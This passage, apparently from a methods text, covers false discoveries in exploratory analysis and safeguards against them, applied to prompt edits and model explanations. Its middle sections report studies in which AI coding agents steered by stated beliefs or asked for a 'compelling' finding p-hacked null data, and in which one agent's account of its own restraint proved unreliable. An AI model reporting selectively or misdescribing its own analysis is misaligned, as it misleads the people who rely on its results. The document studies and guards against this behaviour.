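Correcting for the number of comparisons works only if someone can list them. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a subtler problem, which they called the garden of forking paths. An analyst may run only one test but choose it because of how the data looked. With different data, they would have chosen a different test, and one of the many possible tests would probably have given a striking result too. *The garden of forking paths in visualization* (Pu and Kay, 2018) uses this idea to describe what goes wrong in visual exploration in general, with multiple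 comparisons as one part of the problem.

The choice of analysis can greatly affect the result. In one study, 42 research teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support, while teams that opposed it tended to find that it reduced support.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave this task to AI agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief about immigration, then told it to analyse the data rigorously. The agent fitted 10 statistical models in each of 10 rounds, could see all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 to report. Although the instructions did not specify an answer, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the two camps of human researchers.

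When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare, the gap fell from 0.020 to 0.008, but agents with opposite beliefs still reported opposite effects. At least the remaining 0.008 came from the analysis, since the shuffled data contained no effect to find.

Complete records of the agents' work show that agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results then diverged, and the final choice of which model to report widened the gap further. In a typical case, two agents got similar negative estimates from a simple model. The agent with anti-immigration instructions recorded its estimate as evidence that immigration lowers support, while the other attributed its estimate to differences between countries and added controls. Either response would look reasonable in a published paper.

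Reviewers therefore found little to object to. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of 160 reports on this question and three others, about coffee, social media and gut bacteria. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training checked 40 reports, and a majority of the reviewers passed 31 of them. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, as a journal's readers would, but not the 99 rejected models. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

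Miao and colleagues also used the agents' records to measure how unusual the human teams' results were. For each human result, they calculated what share of 4,392 models that had passed review gave a result at least as extreme. They call this share, doubled to cover both directions, the m-value. If the teams had picked their analyses at random from these models, 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% of all the human results did, and 40% of the statistically significant ones.

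This suggests selective reporting, though the result depends on the collection of analyses. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) points out that adding agents with more extreme beliefs could make the same human result look ordinary. An unusual result also isn't necessarily false, since one analysis may be better than thousands of others.

### Do coding agents p-hack without a push?

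Asher and colleagues studied whether coding agents p-hack, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. According to Miao and colleagues' summary of that study and a similar one, agents inflated their estimates when prompts explicitly pushed them to, but ordinary prompts or hints about the preferred direction moved the results only modestly. On this evidence, the main danger seemed to be a user who wanted to cheat.

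Gunsilius and colleagues recently simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, measured after 6 and 12 months. AI agents were asked to explore the data and provide a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. Reported results should have been significant about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the highest rate among the four agents tested was 98%.

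The wording of the request explains part of this. Nine outcomes at two dates make 18 possible tests. If there were no real effects, 18 independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result about 60% of the time, before the agent tries any subgroups. An agent that looks at all 18 and reports the most compelling one has done what the request asked. People do make requests like this, and a reader who sees only the reported p-value would badly misjudge the strength of the evidence.

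Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this didn't solve the problem, because the agents decided which tests to count after seeing the data. An agent's written account of its own restraint was also unreliable. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search. But when the researchers reran it on many random subsets of the data, it chose its original analysis 2.42 times as often in subsets where that analysis gave a significant result as in subsets where it didn't.

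Agents also differ. In a test on well-known data about the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked the same analysis every time. Gunsilius and colleagues also report that the latest models seem to resist the instructions that state a belief, which swayed Sonnet 4.6. Findings about one generation of agents may therefore overstate or understate the problem in the next.

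Labelling text with a language model adds more analysis choices, such as the model and the prompt wording, before any statistical test. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to label texts for 37 social-science tasks, such as identifying a speaker's political position, and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even with the best models tested, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. Most of these errors were missed effects, but for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt wording gave a significant result. The same risk exists when a second model judges whether a response shows a behaviour, especially if an analyst can reword the yes-or-no question after seeing the rates. CHIVE doesn't allow such rewording.

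### Is exploration really a series of tests?

All this evidence comes from treating a search as a collection of significance tests, some written down and others hidden. Hullman and Gelman (2021) argue in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference* that this misdescribes what analysts do. In their view, an analyst who looks at a chart is checking a model. The analyst expects something, perhaps only vaguely, and notices where the data differ. Those differences suggest a better model, which the analyst then checks.

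Hullman and Gelman give an example using house prices in Ames, Iowa. An analyst plots prices by neighbourhood, then against living area and number of bedrooms. The analyst then models price using those two features and plots the variation in price that the model does not explain. Some of these steps look exploratory and others confirmatory, but each depends on the one before. Hullman and Gelman conclude that the two kinds of analysis cannot be cleanly separated, and that software should help people state their expectations and compare the data with them. Software that only counts comparisons does not address the underlying problem.

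The objection is persuasive for prompt edits. In the randomNum investigation, the mistake stayed common when the parameter names sounded like limits and became rare when they didn't. Treating these results as unrelated tests, and requiring stronger evidence for each because there were several, would ignore the best evidence, which is that the results form a consistent pattern.

Zgraggen replies, in effect, that comparisons are tests even if nobody formalises them. He describes a charity worker who looks at ten years of charts to see whether the thank-you gift affects how many new donors give again. Nine years look alike, but in the other, when the gift was a USB drive, noticeably more donors returned. The p-value for that year is 0.028 when it is tested alone and 0.306 after correcting for all ten years. The data were random. Savvides, Henelius and colleagues (2023) agree in *Visual Data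 Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure*, and distinguish comparisons within one view of the data from comparisons between views.

The two sides disagree more about the remedy than about the facts. Hullman and Gelman cite the experiment with the 28 students as evidence that visual tools encourage informal conclusions that nobody checks. The sales experiment supports their preferred remedy, because showing uncertainty reduced false discoveries without any counting. Their account is also the better guide to how to search, but it is a weaker defence of what an analyst finally reports, because people can find a sensible story for almost any order of results, and a shared baseline can make several false effects agree. The randomNum pattern is convincing mainly because the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

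### From data analysis to counterfactual explanations

The students, sales managers and coding agents in these experiments all looked for patterns in fixed datasets, not for counterfactual explanations. Their results apply most directly to claims about slices, and least to a single decision by a deterministic classifier, which doesn't depend on chance.

The binomial arithmetic applies directly to edits to a language model's prompt, but it gives only the chance of accepting an edit that has no effect. The false discovery rate, which is the share of findings that are false, also depends on how many of the tested edits really work. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 edits on a behaviour that appears in 50% of responses, draws 30 responses per version, accepts any shift of 30 points or more, and catches 80% of the real effects. About 24% of the findings are false if 100 of the edits really work,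 and 77% if only 10 do.

An agent that tests its best guesses is closer to the first case, and a tool that deletes every sentence in turn is probably closer to the second. With a 50-point threshold, the analyst should expect about 0.1 false findings in either case, but would miss many weaker effects.

About one claim in eight failed CHIVE's replication step, which is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of how often a search produces false findings. Half of the claims concerned edits that had made little difference, so this figure isn't a false discovery rate. Some of the failures could also be due to chance. If a behaviour occurs half the time, an edit with no effect on it will still appear to shift its rate by more than 15 percentage points in about a quarter of comparisons between batches of 30.

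## Which safeguards reduce false findings?

The simplest safeguards change the standard a p-value must meet. Suppose an analyst tests ten edits to a prompt. Six have the p-values below, and the other four have p-values of at least 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
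| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

Without correction, all six edits would pass at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.5%. Only two edits pass at that limit. The correction keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives the edit at rank k a limit of k/10 × 5%. It finds the last rank whose p-value is within its limit and accepts every edit up to that rank. Here that is rank 4, so four edits pass, including the third, whose p-value exceeds its own limit. If the tests are independent, this keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5%. The procedure allows an occasional false finding in exchange for missing fewer real effects.

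Both methods need the complete list of tests. If the analyst tests ten more edits and finds nothing, every limit in the table halves. The third and fourth edits then no longer pass, although their results haven't changed. By then, the analyst may have designed several new edits around them. When analysts choose each test based on earlier results, they don't know at the start how many tests they will run. The analyst could halve the limit with every test, which works for a search of any length, but by the tenth test the p-value would have to be below 0.005%.

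### Spending a budget of error

Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, addressed this problem with alpha-investing, a method that Foster and Stine had published in 2008. The analyst starts with a budget of error and stakes part of it on each test. A test that finds nothing uses up slightly more than its stake, and a discovery earns a reward:

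W(j) = W(j − 1) + 0.05 if pⱼ ≤ αⱼ

W(j) = W(j − 1) − αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) otherwise

W(j) is the budget after test j, and αⱼ is both the stake and the limit for the p-value. For a 5% target, the budget usually starts at 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The analyst can choose any rule for setting the stakes, as long as the budget never becomes negative. One of Zhao and colleagues' rules spreads the whole budget over the next ten tests and recalculates the stake after each discovery. It would work like this:

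| Test | Stake | p-value | Discovery? | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0047 | 0.200 | no | 0.0428 |
| 2 | 0.0047 | 0.006 | no | 0.0380 |
| 3 | 0.0047 | 0.001 | yes | 0.0880 |
| 4 | 0.0087 | 0.006 | yes | 0.1380 |
| 5 | 0.0136 | 0.030 | no | 0.1242 |

The method never revises a decision, so the analyst can safely build on earlier discoveries. However, the order of the tests matters. A p-value of 0.006 is not significant in the second test but is in the fourth, because the discovery in between has enlarged the budget. It therefore helps to test the most promising ideas first.

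The best rule depends on how many effects are real. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, the rule in the table found more than a constant-stake rule when real effects were common, because frequent discoveries kept the budget high. The constant-stake rule found more when real effects were rare. Zhao and colleagues also designed a hybrid that switches between the two based on the share of recent tests that produced discoveries. For claims about slices, they suggest smaller stakes when a slice contains few cases.

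All of this depends on an accurate count of the tests, which people rarely keep. Zhao and colleagues' software, AWARE, counts them automatically. It treats every filtered chart as a test of whether the filter makes a difference, and a gauge beside the charts shows the remaining error budget. Users can delete a test if they only wanted to see what the data contained. Automatic counting partly addresses the problem of unreported comparisons, of which Zgraggen found 620. But an analyst can misuse the delete button by looking at a dull chart and then deciding that it was never a test, which restores error budget that was already used.

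Alpha-investing's guarantee is also limited because it controls only the marginal false discovery rate, roughly the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. Suppose half of all searches report one finding, which is false, and the other half report 99 findings, all true. The marginal rate is 0.5/50, or 1%, but the average share of false findings per search is 50%. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) warns that the two rates can differ greatly when results vary a lot between searches.

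Later methods control the ordinary false discovery rate. *SAFFRON* (2018) includes a modified form of alpha-investing that controls this rate for independent tests. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) describes LORD++ as the equivalent of Benjamini-Hochberg for tests that arrive one at a time. Requiring independence is a serious restriction for prompt edits, because analysts often compare many edits with the same 30 baseline responses, which makes the tests dependent. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) relaxes the requirement for tests that are positively related to nearby tests in the sequence.

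A more flexible approach replaces p-values with e-values. When there is no effect, an e-value averages at most 1, so it reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time. *CADS* (2026), which measures how much language models help to choose biological experiments, uses a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values that works regardless of how the tests depend on each other. The experimenter can explore freely and stop at any time. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) recommends such safeguards for language-model agents that generate one hypothesis after another.

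If the budget runs out, the analyst should in theory stop exploring. Zhao and colleagues leave ways to recover to future work, but suggest that recovery may require new data.

### Setting data aside

An analyst can explore one part of the data freely and keep the rest as a holdout for testing. If five ideas seem worth checking, the analyst needs to correct for only five tests on the holdout, however many charts they viewed while exploring.

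De Stefani, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *VIZREC*, point out three drawbacks of using a holdout. Nothing seen during exploration counts as a finding until the holdout confirms it, which is awkward when one observation leads to another. Splitting the data also leaves less for both exploration and testing. If the analyst runs more than one test on the holdout, those tests need their own correction for multiple comparisons.

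Zhao and colleagues calculate how much splitting the data reduces the chance of detecting a real difference. In their example, two groups of 500 records each have true averages that differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. A test on all the data has 99% power, meaning it detects the difference 99% of the time. If the analyst splits the data in half and requires both halves to pass, power falls to about 76%. Part of this drop comes from a stricter standard, because a difference that doesn't exist passes both tests only 0.25% of the time, compared with 5% for the single test. A single test with a limit of 0.25% would have about 87% power, so the split itself accounts for about 11 percentage points of the drop.

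### Calibrating a search with decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents JANUS, a procedure for finding which kinds of question a language model gets wrong. JANUS combines a holdout with decoys. It begins with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. Each property defines a slice of the questions, and JANUS compares the model's error rates inside and outside that slice.

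To see how large a difference can arise by chance, JANUS shuffles a property's yes and no labels among the examples. The numbers of yeses and noes stay the same, but the shuffled property, called a decoy, no longer has any connection with the errors. If L is the number of real properties and K is the number of decoys, JANUS estimates the false share of the properties that reach a threshold as

(L/K) × (decoys that reach it) / (real properties that reach it)

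Suppose there are 10 properties and 200 decoys, and that 6 properties and 8 decoys show a difference of at least 25 percentage points. Since 4% of the decoys reach this threshold, about 0.4 of the 10 properties should reach it by chance. The estimated share of false findings among the 6 properties is therefore 0.4/6, or 7%. If 7 properties and 16 decoys reach a threshold of 20 points, the estimate rises to 11%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold with an estimate of at most 10%, which here would be 25 points.

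Each property that passes is then tested on the holdout set. The two groups' error rates must differ by at least 10 points in the same direction as before, and both groups must contain enough examples.

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on a task they built to contain a strong pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find renewal codes in a set of linked tables. Some questions needed only one lookup, from project to code. Others needed three lookups, from project to vendor, from vendor to subsidiary and from subsidiary to code. On one three-lookup question, the model stopped after the first lookup and gave the vendor's identifier as the answer. It answered 102 of the 160 questions correctly. JANUS used 80 of the questions for discovery and the other 80 as the holdout, and confirmed six patterns. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the error rate was for questions with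 each property.

| Property | Discovery | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Three lookups from project to code | +67 | +48 |
| Three lookups, indirect question | +55 | +42 |
| Three lookups, indirect question, similar rows as distractors | +44 | +34 |
| Three lookups, similar rows as distractors | +27 | +42 |
| Three lookups, tables written as running text | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | −25 | −30 |

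The first five items on the list are one pattern because they all involve the longer chain of lookups, so reporting them as five separate weaknesses would be a mistake.

JANUS then found no patterns on two public benchmarks. It tested 7 properties on MuSiQue, where the model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly, and 41 properties on part of LongBench v2, where the model answered 56 of 115 correctly. SliceLine, a program that searches for slices with high error rates, found some that looked interesting, including a LongBench slice with a 93% error rate.

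An additional analysis of LongBench shows how such a lead can disappear. In the discovery data, questions with many named entities had an error rate 36 points lower than the others. The p-value was 0.008 before correction, but the Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment for the 34 eligible properties raised it to 0.28. In the holdout, the difference shrank to 5 points.

JANUS has two serious weaknesses. Repantis and colleagues measured its false reports by shuffling the errors 50,000 times, so that every remaining pattern was due to chance. They applied Benjamini-Hochberg to the same data with the same 10% limit and the same holdout check. These are the shares of shuffles with at least one false pattern:

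| Data | JANUS, before holdout | JANUS, after holdout | Benjamini-Hochberg, before holdout | Benjamini-Hochberg, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

The high rate for LongBench comes largely from using only 100 decoys for 41 properties. Even a single property can pass if its difference is larger than every decoy's, because the estimated share of false findings is then zero. If no property has a real difference, the largest of the 141 differences has a 41 in 141 chance (29%) of belonging to a property rather than a decoy. The measured rate was a little lower, probably because of ties and overlaps between properties. Using 1,000 decoys reduced the rate, measured before the holdout check, to about 10%.

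The other weakness is low power. In simulations with one real pattern, JANUS confirmed a 5-point difference at most 1% of the time and a 15-point difference between 4% and 10% of the time. Reaching 80% power required a difference of about 36 points at the sample sizes of the first two datasets and 46 points at LongBench's sample size. The absence of findings on the benchmarks is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no moderate weaknesses there.

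Benjamini-Hochberg selected the same six patterns in the linked tables and none on the benchmarks, and made fewer false reports in the simulations. Repantis and colleagues don't claim that JANUS is better, and this evidence favors Benjamini-Hochberg for analysts who can calculate valid p-values. The holdout check is worth keeping with either method, because it removed more than two-thirds of the false reports in most of these comparisons and over 60% in the rest.

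### Locking each analysis before its data arrive

A holdout gives up data that could have made the final estimate more precise. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with Lock Before Reveal, a rule for agents that analyse randomised experiments.

Suppose an online bookshop gives a random half of its customers a discount and measures how much everyone spends. Spending varies so much between customers that a small effect is hard to see. If the analyst can predict each customer's spending from past orders, subtracting the predictions removes much of this variation. Past orders can be summarised in many ways, so He and colleagues have an agent search for good summaries. But the agent may choose a summary because it makes the discount look effective.

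Under the rule, the software divides the customers into batches and repeats four steps:

1. The agent proposes new ways to predict spending.
2. The software fixes the complete analysis of the next batch.
3. It reveals that batch's results and permanently adds them to the estimate.
4. It uses the same results to decide which proposals to keep for later batches.

Every result therefore counts as evidence and guides the search, but never affects how its own batch is analysed. He and colleagues prove that the estimated effect is unbiased however the agent searches, provided that the experimenters know each person's probability of receiving the treatment (here, the discount). This is because, once the analysis is fixed, only the random assignment of the discount can affect the error, and it favours neither overestimates nor underestimates.

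The rule was tested with eleven language models, each of which analysed 240 experiments in which the treatment had no effect. The models saw the estimated effect after each of ten rounds. A false positive was a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, which should occur 5% of the time.

| Procedure | False positives |
|---|---|
| Search and report on the same data | 11.1% |
| Lock Before Reveal | 6.8% |
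| First analysis, with no search | 7.5% |

The rule removed the excess caused by searching, but the false-positive rate stayed above 5%. Searching can't explain the remainder, because the models' first analyses had a similar rate. In a larger check with 2,000 new random assignments and a real effect, the intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time, as they should. The order of events matters, because when He and colleagues applied the analyses proposed under the rule to all the data and reported the most significant one, 9% to 12% of results were false positives, depending on the model.

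The rule also made confidence intervals 13% to 17% narrower than with no adjustment, depending on the model. The usual alternative, which reserved three of the ten batches for the search, made them 2% to 7% wider, because losing that data widened the intervals more than the better predictions narrowed them.

However, the treatment and outcome were fixed from the start, and the agents searched only for a better adjustment. In this form, the rule wouldn't stop an agent from measuring 18 outcomes and reporting the most impressive one. The rule also works only if the data arrive in batches or someone can hide them until the analysis is ready.

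### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

In ordinary preregistration, researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data. This offers little protection when the data are a language model's outputs, because a researcher can privately try fifty prompts and then register the one that worked. Rerunning that prompt doesn't expose the problem, since the same model will often produce the same labels again.

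Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register it with precise criteria for which future models are eligible. They then run the procedure on the first eligible model released after registration, so they can't tune their prompts to that model in advance.

They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate widely available language models, so models that labeled a substantial share of them "AI" were wrong. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half the pairs.

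Thomas and colleagues combined 20 models with 11 settings, which varied the prompt's wording, the output's randomness and the number of items per request. They counted a manipulation as successful if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews "AI" or chose the later day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. Of the 23 manipulations that worked on the reviews, 17 (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of the 44 (73%) that worked on the diaries. They then registered their own experiment. Six of the seven manipulations that worked on the last model before registration failed on the first model released afterwards.

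Across all models and settings, 24% of usable diary results reached 53%. When a setting had reached 53% on one model, it did so again on the next model 27% of the time. Searching the old model therefore gave almost no advantage on the new one, which is what the method should achieve. But about a quarter of the results were still false, because 53% is easy to reach with only 100 pairs, and someone who guessed every answer would reach it 31% of the time. For the reviews, the overall rate was 12% and the repeat rate was 26%, so some manipulations did carry over.

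The method didn't noticeably reduce the power to detect real effects in the diary task, compared with measuring again on the same model. The median wait was short, at about ten days. A dishonest researcher could still register many plans and publish only the successful one, although public registries make this harder.

The method suits studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, such as one that answers yes-or-no questions about another model's responses. It is less suitable for explaining one model's behaviour. If renaming two parameters stops Gemma from making a mistake but has no effect on a newer model, the explanation may still be correct for Gemma.

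### Stating expectations first

Analysts can make a much smaller commitment by writing down what they expect before they look at the data. Koonchanok and colleagues tested this with 80 people recruited online. Each saw 16 scatterplots on topics such as programmers' income and free time, and had to state the true relationship between the two quantities. Most plots contained only nine points, and some were misleading. Half the participants first drew the line they expected to see.

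People who stated their expectations drew correct conclusions 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for those who didn't, and had a lower false discovery rate (47.2% versus 53.5%). Both groups took about 53 minutes. In a second experiment with 120 people, Koonchanok and colleagues highlighted the points that contradicted each person's expectation, or displayed the uncertainty in the data, but neither addition helped.

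The design probably favoured people who relied on their expectations. The researchers had asked 40 other people about each topic, chosen the questions with a clear average answer and set the "true" relationship to match it, so common sense was usually right. An analyst investigating strange behaviour in a language model may have wrong expectations. Participants also seemed to hold on to their expectations too firmly. Those who had drawn a line first were less likely to trust the larger samples, which were the most reliable. One participant rejected a large sample because it "didn't match with my belief".

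Even with this help, nearly half of the discoveries were false, so stating expectations can't replace a proper test. But it does leave a useful record, because an analyst who writes "removing this sentence will halve the rate" before running the edit can't later present a small increase as the predicted result.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ mainly in what the analyst has to fix before seeing the data. The table assumes a 5% level where one applies.

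| Method | Fixed in advance | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | the number of tests | at most a 5% chance of any false finding | misses many weaker effects in long lists |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | the full list of tests | false discovery rate of at most 5% for independent tests | misses some weaker effects, but fewer than Bonferroni |
| Alpha-investing | the stake for each test | marginal false discovery rate of at most 5% | misses effects tested when the budget is low |
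| Holdout | the hypotheses taken to the holdout | 5% risk per test, before any correction | misses effects too weak to show in part of the data |
| JANUS | the properties and reporting limits | none | missed most differences of 15 points or less in simulations |
| Lock Before Reveal | treatment, outcome and each batch's analysis | unbiased estimate, with valid intervals in large samples | early batches get a less refined analysis |
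| Preregistration for the next model | the whole procedure and the eligible models | none for the error rate | misses effects that only current models show |
| Stating expectations | the expected answer | none | may lead people to dismiss real surprises |

When an automated search deletes each sentence of a prompt in turn, all the tests are known from the start, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits it well. A person who chooses each test based on the previous result needs alpha-investing or one of its successors, because the full list of tests isn't known in advance. Testing a claim that model errors are concentrated in certain slices of the data usually requires a holdout set, because correct answers are expensive to collect.

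Many of these methods also need evidence of the order in which steps were taken. Transluce's analysis plans can provide some of it, because they specify the queries and instructions before any of them run. But an analyst who has already read the transcripts can still write a plan to fit what they saw.

### Running the system again

Most of these methods were invented for data that are hard to replace, but a language model can produce new responses on request. This makes replication the most useful safeguard for prompt edits. The analyst can search freely, keep the candidates that look promising, and test each one on responses not used in the search.

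In the earlier search through 1,000 edits, with 30 responses per version, only 10 of the edits really work. If those 10 lower the behaviour rate from 50% to about 12%, about 8 of them pass, along with about 27 useless edits.

For each of the 35 edits that passed the first test, the analyst then draws 100 new responses to each version and requires a shift of at least 20 points in the same direction. A useless edit passes this second test only about 0.3% of the time, so on average 0.08 of the 27 useless edits remain, while nearly all of the 8 real edits pass. The false share falls from 77% to about 1%. The second test needs 7,000 responses, compared with at least 30,000 for the search. Because these responses are new, they take no data away from the search, as a holdout would, and the second test can be both stricter and more sensitive than the first.

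The analyst should also collect new responses to the original prompt, to avoid regression to the mean. As in any confirmatory test, the analyst should choose the edit, the question and the required shift before retesting. If many candidates are retested, the results still need a correction for multiple comparisons, but only for the number retested.

Retesting a finding on new responses guards against chance results but not against mistakes in the method. If the scoring question is worded so that evasive answers count as correct, they will still count as correct in the next thousand responses. An edit that accidentally changes two things will also pass every retest. It helps to have someone else rewrite the edit from a description, because an effect that depends on the exact wording will often disappear.

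To make a general claim, the analyst needs new prompts. In the randomNum case, an analyst who suspects that the names "max" and "min" generally mislead Gemma could write 20 new scripts in which parameters with those names don't act as limits, plus a second version of each script with neutral names. If the names made no difference, the mistake would be equally likely to be rarer or more common in the neutral version, leaving ties aside. There would then be about a 2% chance that it was rarer in at least 15 of the 20 scripts. The analyst should choose the scripts before seeing any results, since dropping the unhelpful ones afterwards would bring back the original problem.

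Analysts can check a suspected pattern in a deterministic classifier by testing new cases, since rerunning an old one gives the same output. An analyst who thinks that a loan model treats young applicants more harshly can invent hundreds of new applications, change only the age in each and record the decisions. The analyst doesn't need to know whether those applicants would have repaid, because the claim concerns only the model's output. The invented applications have to resemble real ones, or the result may describe people the model will never assess.

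## If several counterfactuals hold, which one explains the behaviour?

A counterfactual can pass every retest without showing which part of the edit is responsible, whether the same cause operates on other prompts, or whether a second cause would have produced the behaviour anyway.

### Valid edits that mislead

Suppose a chatbot states the maximum dose of a drug in 80% of its responses when the prompt begins "I'm a nurse and I need this quickly", and in 20% when that sentence is deleted. The sentence contains both a profession and a request for speed, so removing either could explain the drop. Testing each half separately might give 78% for "I'm a nurse" and 22% for "I need this quickly", which would suggest that the profession explains the difference.

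An analyst can split a short sentence by hand, but a language model that rewrites a whole passage may make small changes that nobody notices. *RATE* (2024) describes a way to detect them in a study of reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. A language model rewrites a text to change one attribute, such as its sentiment, and then rewrites it again to change that attribute back. The scores didn't return to where they started, so the rewrites had also altered something else, such as grammar or tone. Comparing texts rewritten once with texts rewritten twice is therefore fairer than comparing either with the originals, provided that the rewriter makes similar unintended changes each time.

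An unrealistic edit causes a related problem, because it changes the chosen feature and also makes the input strange. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2021) discusses this for software that classifies images such as X-rays. Researchers commonly test a region of an image by covering it with black pixels. The output may then change because the signs of disease have gone, or because the classifier was not trained on X-rays with black patches. Blurring the region may leave enough of the disease visible to understate the region's importance. White and colleagues instead fill the region with the matching part of a computer-generated healthy version of the same X-ray.

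Suppose nobody under 25 in a loan model's training data has worked for more than seven years. An analyst changes a 40-year-old applicant's age to 20 but leaves 15 years of employment in place. If the decision flips, the counterfactual is valid. But the model had no data on such people, so the flip is weak evidence of how it treats 20-year-olds who actually apply.

An edit can also be clean and realistic but apply to only one case. In an example from Amgoud and Cooper, a classifier recommends an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity:

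| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

For a climber on a mild day, the weather is a necessary reason for recommending the mountain, because any other temperature would change the recommendation. But mild weather doesn't explain trips to the mountain in general, since a reader goes to the cinema on a mild day and a skier goes to the mountain on a freezing one. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that people tend to extend such explanations to cases they don't fit, and so become overconfident.

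### Two causes that each suffice

Suppose a system prompt contains both "Be concise" and "Use at most 50 words". The table shows how often the model gives a short answer to each version of the prompt.

| | Word limit kept | Word limit removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" kept | 96% | 94% |
| "Be concise" removed | 95% | 8% |

Deleting either instruction alone barely changes the behaviour, so an analyst who tests one deletion at a time would conclude that neither matters. Deleting both shows that together they account for nearly all of the behaviour. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The standard example is a prisoner shot by a firing squad when any one of the shots would have been fatal.

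The but-for test counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, so it fails in cases of overdetermination. Philosophers disagree about what should replace it. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) considers a forest fire with two arsonists, where either match would have been enough. It treats the two matches together as the cause, because the outcome changes only if both do. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) assumes that each event counts as a cause in such cases. Experiments can't settle which definition is right, since the two agree on all the facts. An analyst can avoid the dispute by reporting that either instruction is enough to keep the answers short.

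*Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) distinguishes between ensuring a new outcome and removing something that ensured the old one. Deleting "Be concise" removes one of the things that ensured a short answer, but it doesn't ensure a longer one. A developer who wants longer answers therefore has to make that deletion, even though it has no visible effect by itself.

The classifications of trained models may often be overdetermined. White and colleagues started from a healthy version of each diseased X-ray and put back one region of the original at a time. In one example, either of two regions was enough to raise the predicted probability of disease above 99%. They found at least two such regions in 17% of the X-rays. That figure depends on the 99% threshold and leaves out cases in which two different pairs of regions would each have been enough. They also replaced diseased regions with healthy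 ones. Replacing a single region changed the classification for only about one X-ray in six, and most needed two, three or four replacements.

Adding text can reveal causes that deleting it misses. If the analyst started with neither instruction and added "Be concise", its effect would be obvious. The opposite is true in the randomNum case, where "max" and "min" caused Gemma's mistakes mainly in combination, so adding only one of them to a neutral name would have caused few. An analyst who suspects that two causes interact should test all four combinations, which takes 120 responses at 30 per combination. Testing every pair of sentences in a long prompt would take far more responses, but the analyst can first delete whole blocks, such as all the instructions about style, and then search within any block whose deletion changes the behaviour.

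### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this kind of ambiguity is widespread in research on the internals of neural networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons, it found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

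Methods for explaining neural networks can produce similar results on randomly initialised networks, which have the usual structure but random weights because they haven't been trained. The paper cites studies in which researchers used sparse autoencoders and found apparently meaningful features in such networks. In other studies, researchers found circuits in random networks too. Circuits are small parts of a network that seem to carry out a task.

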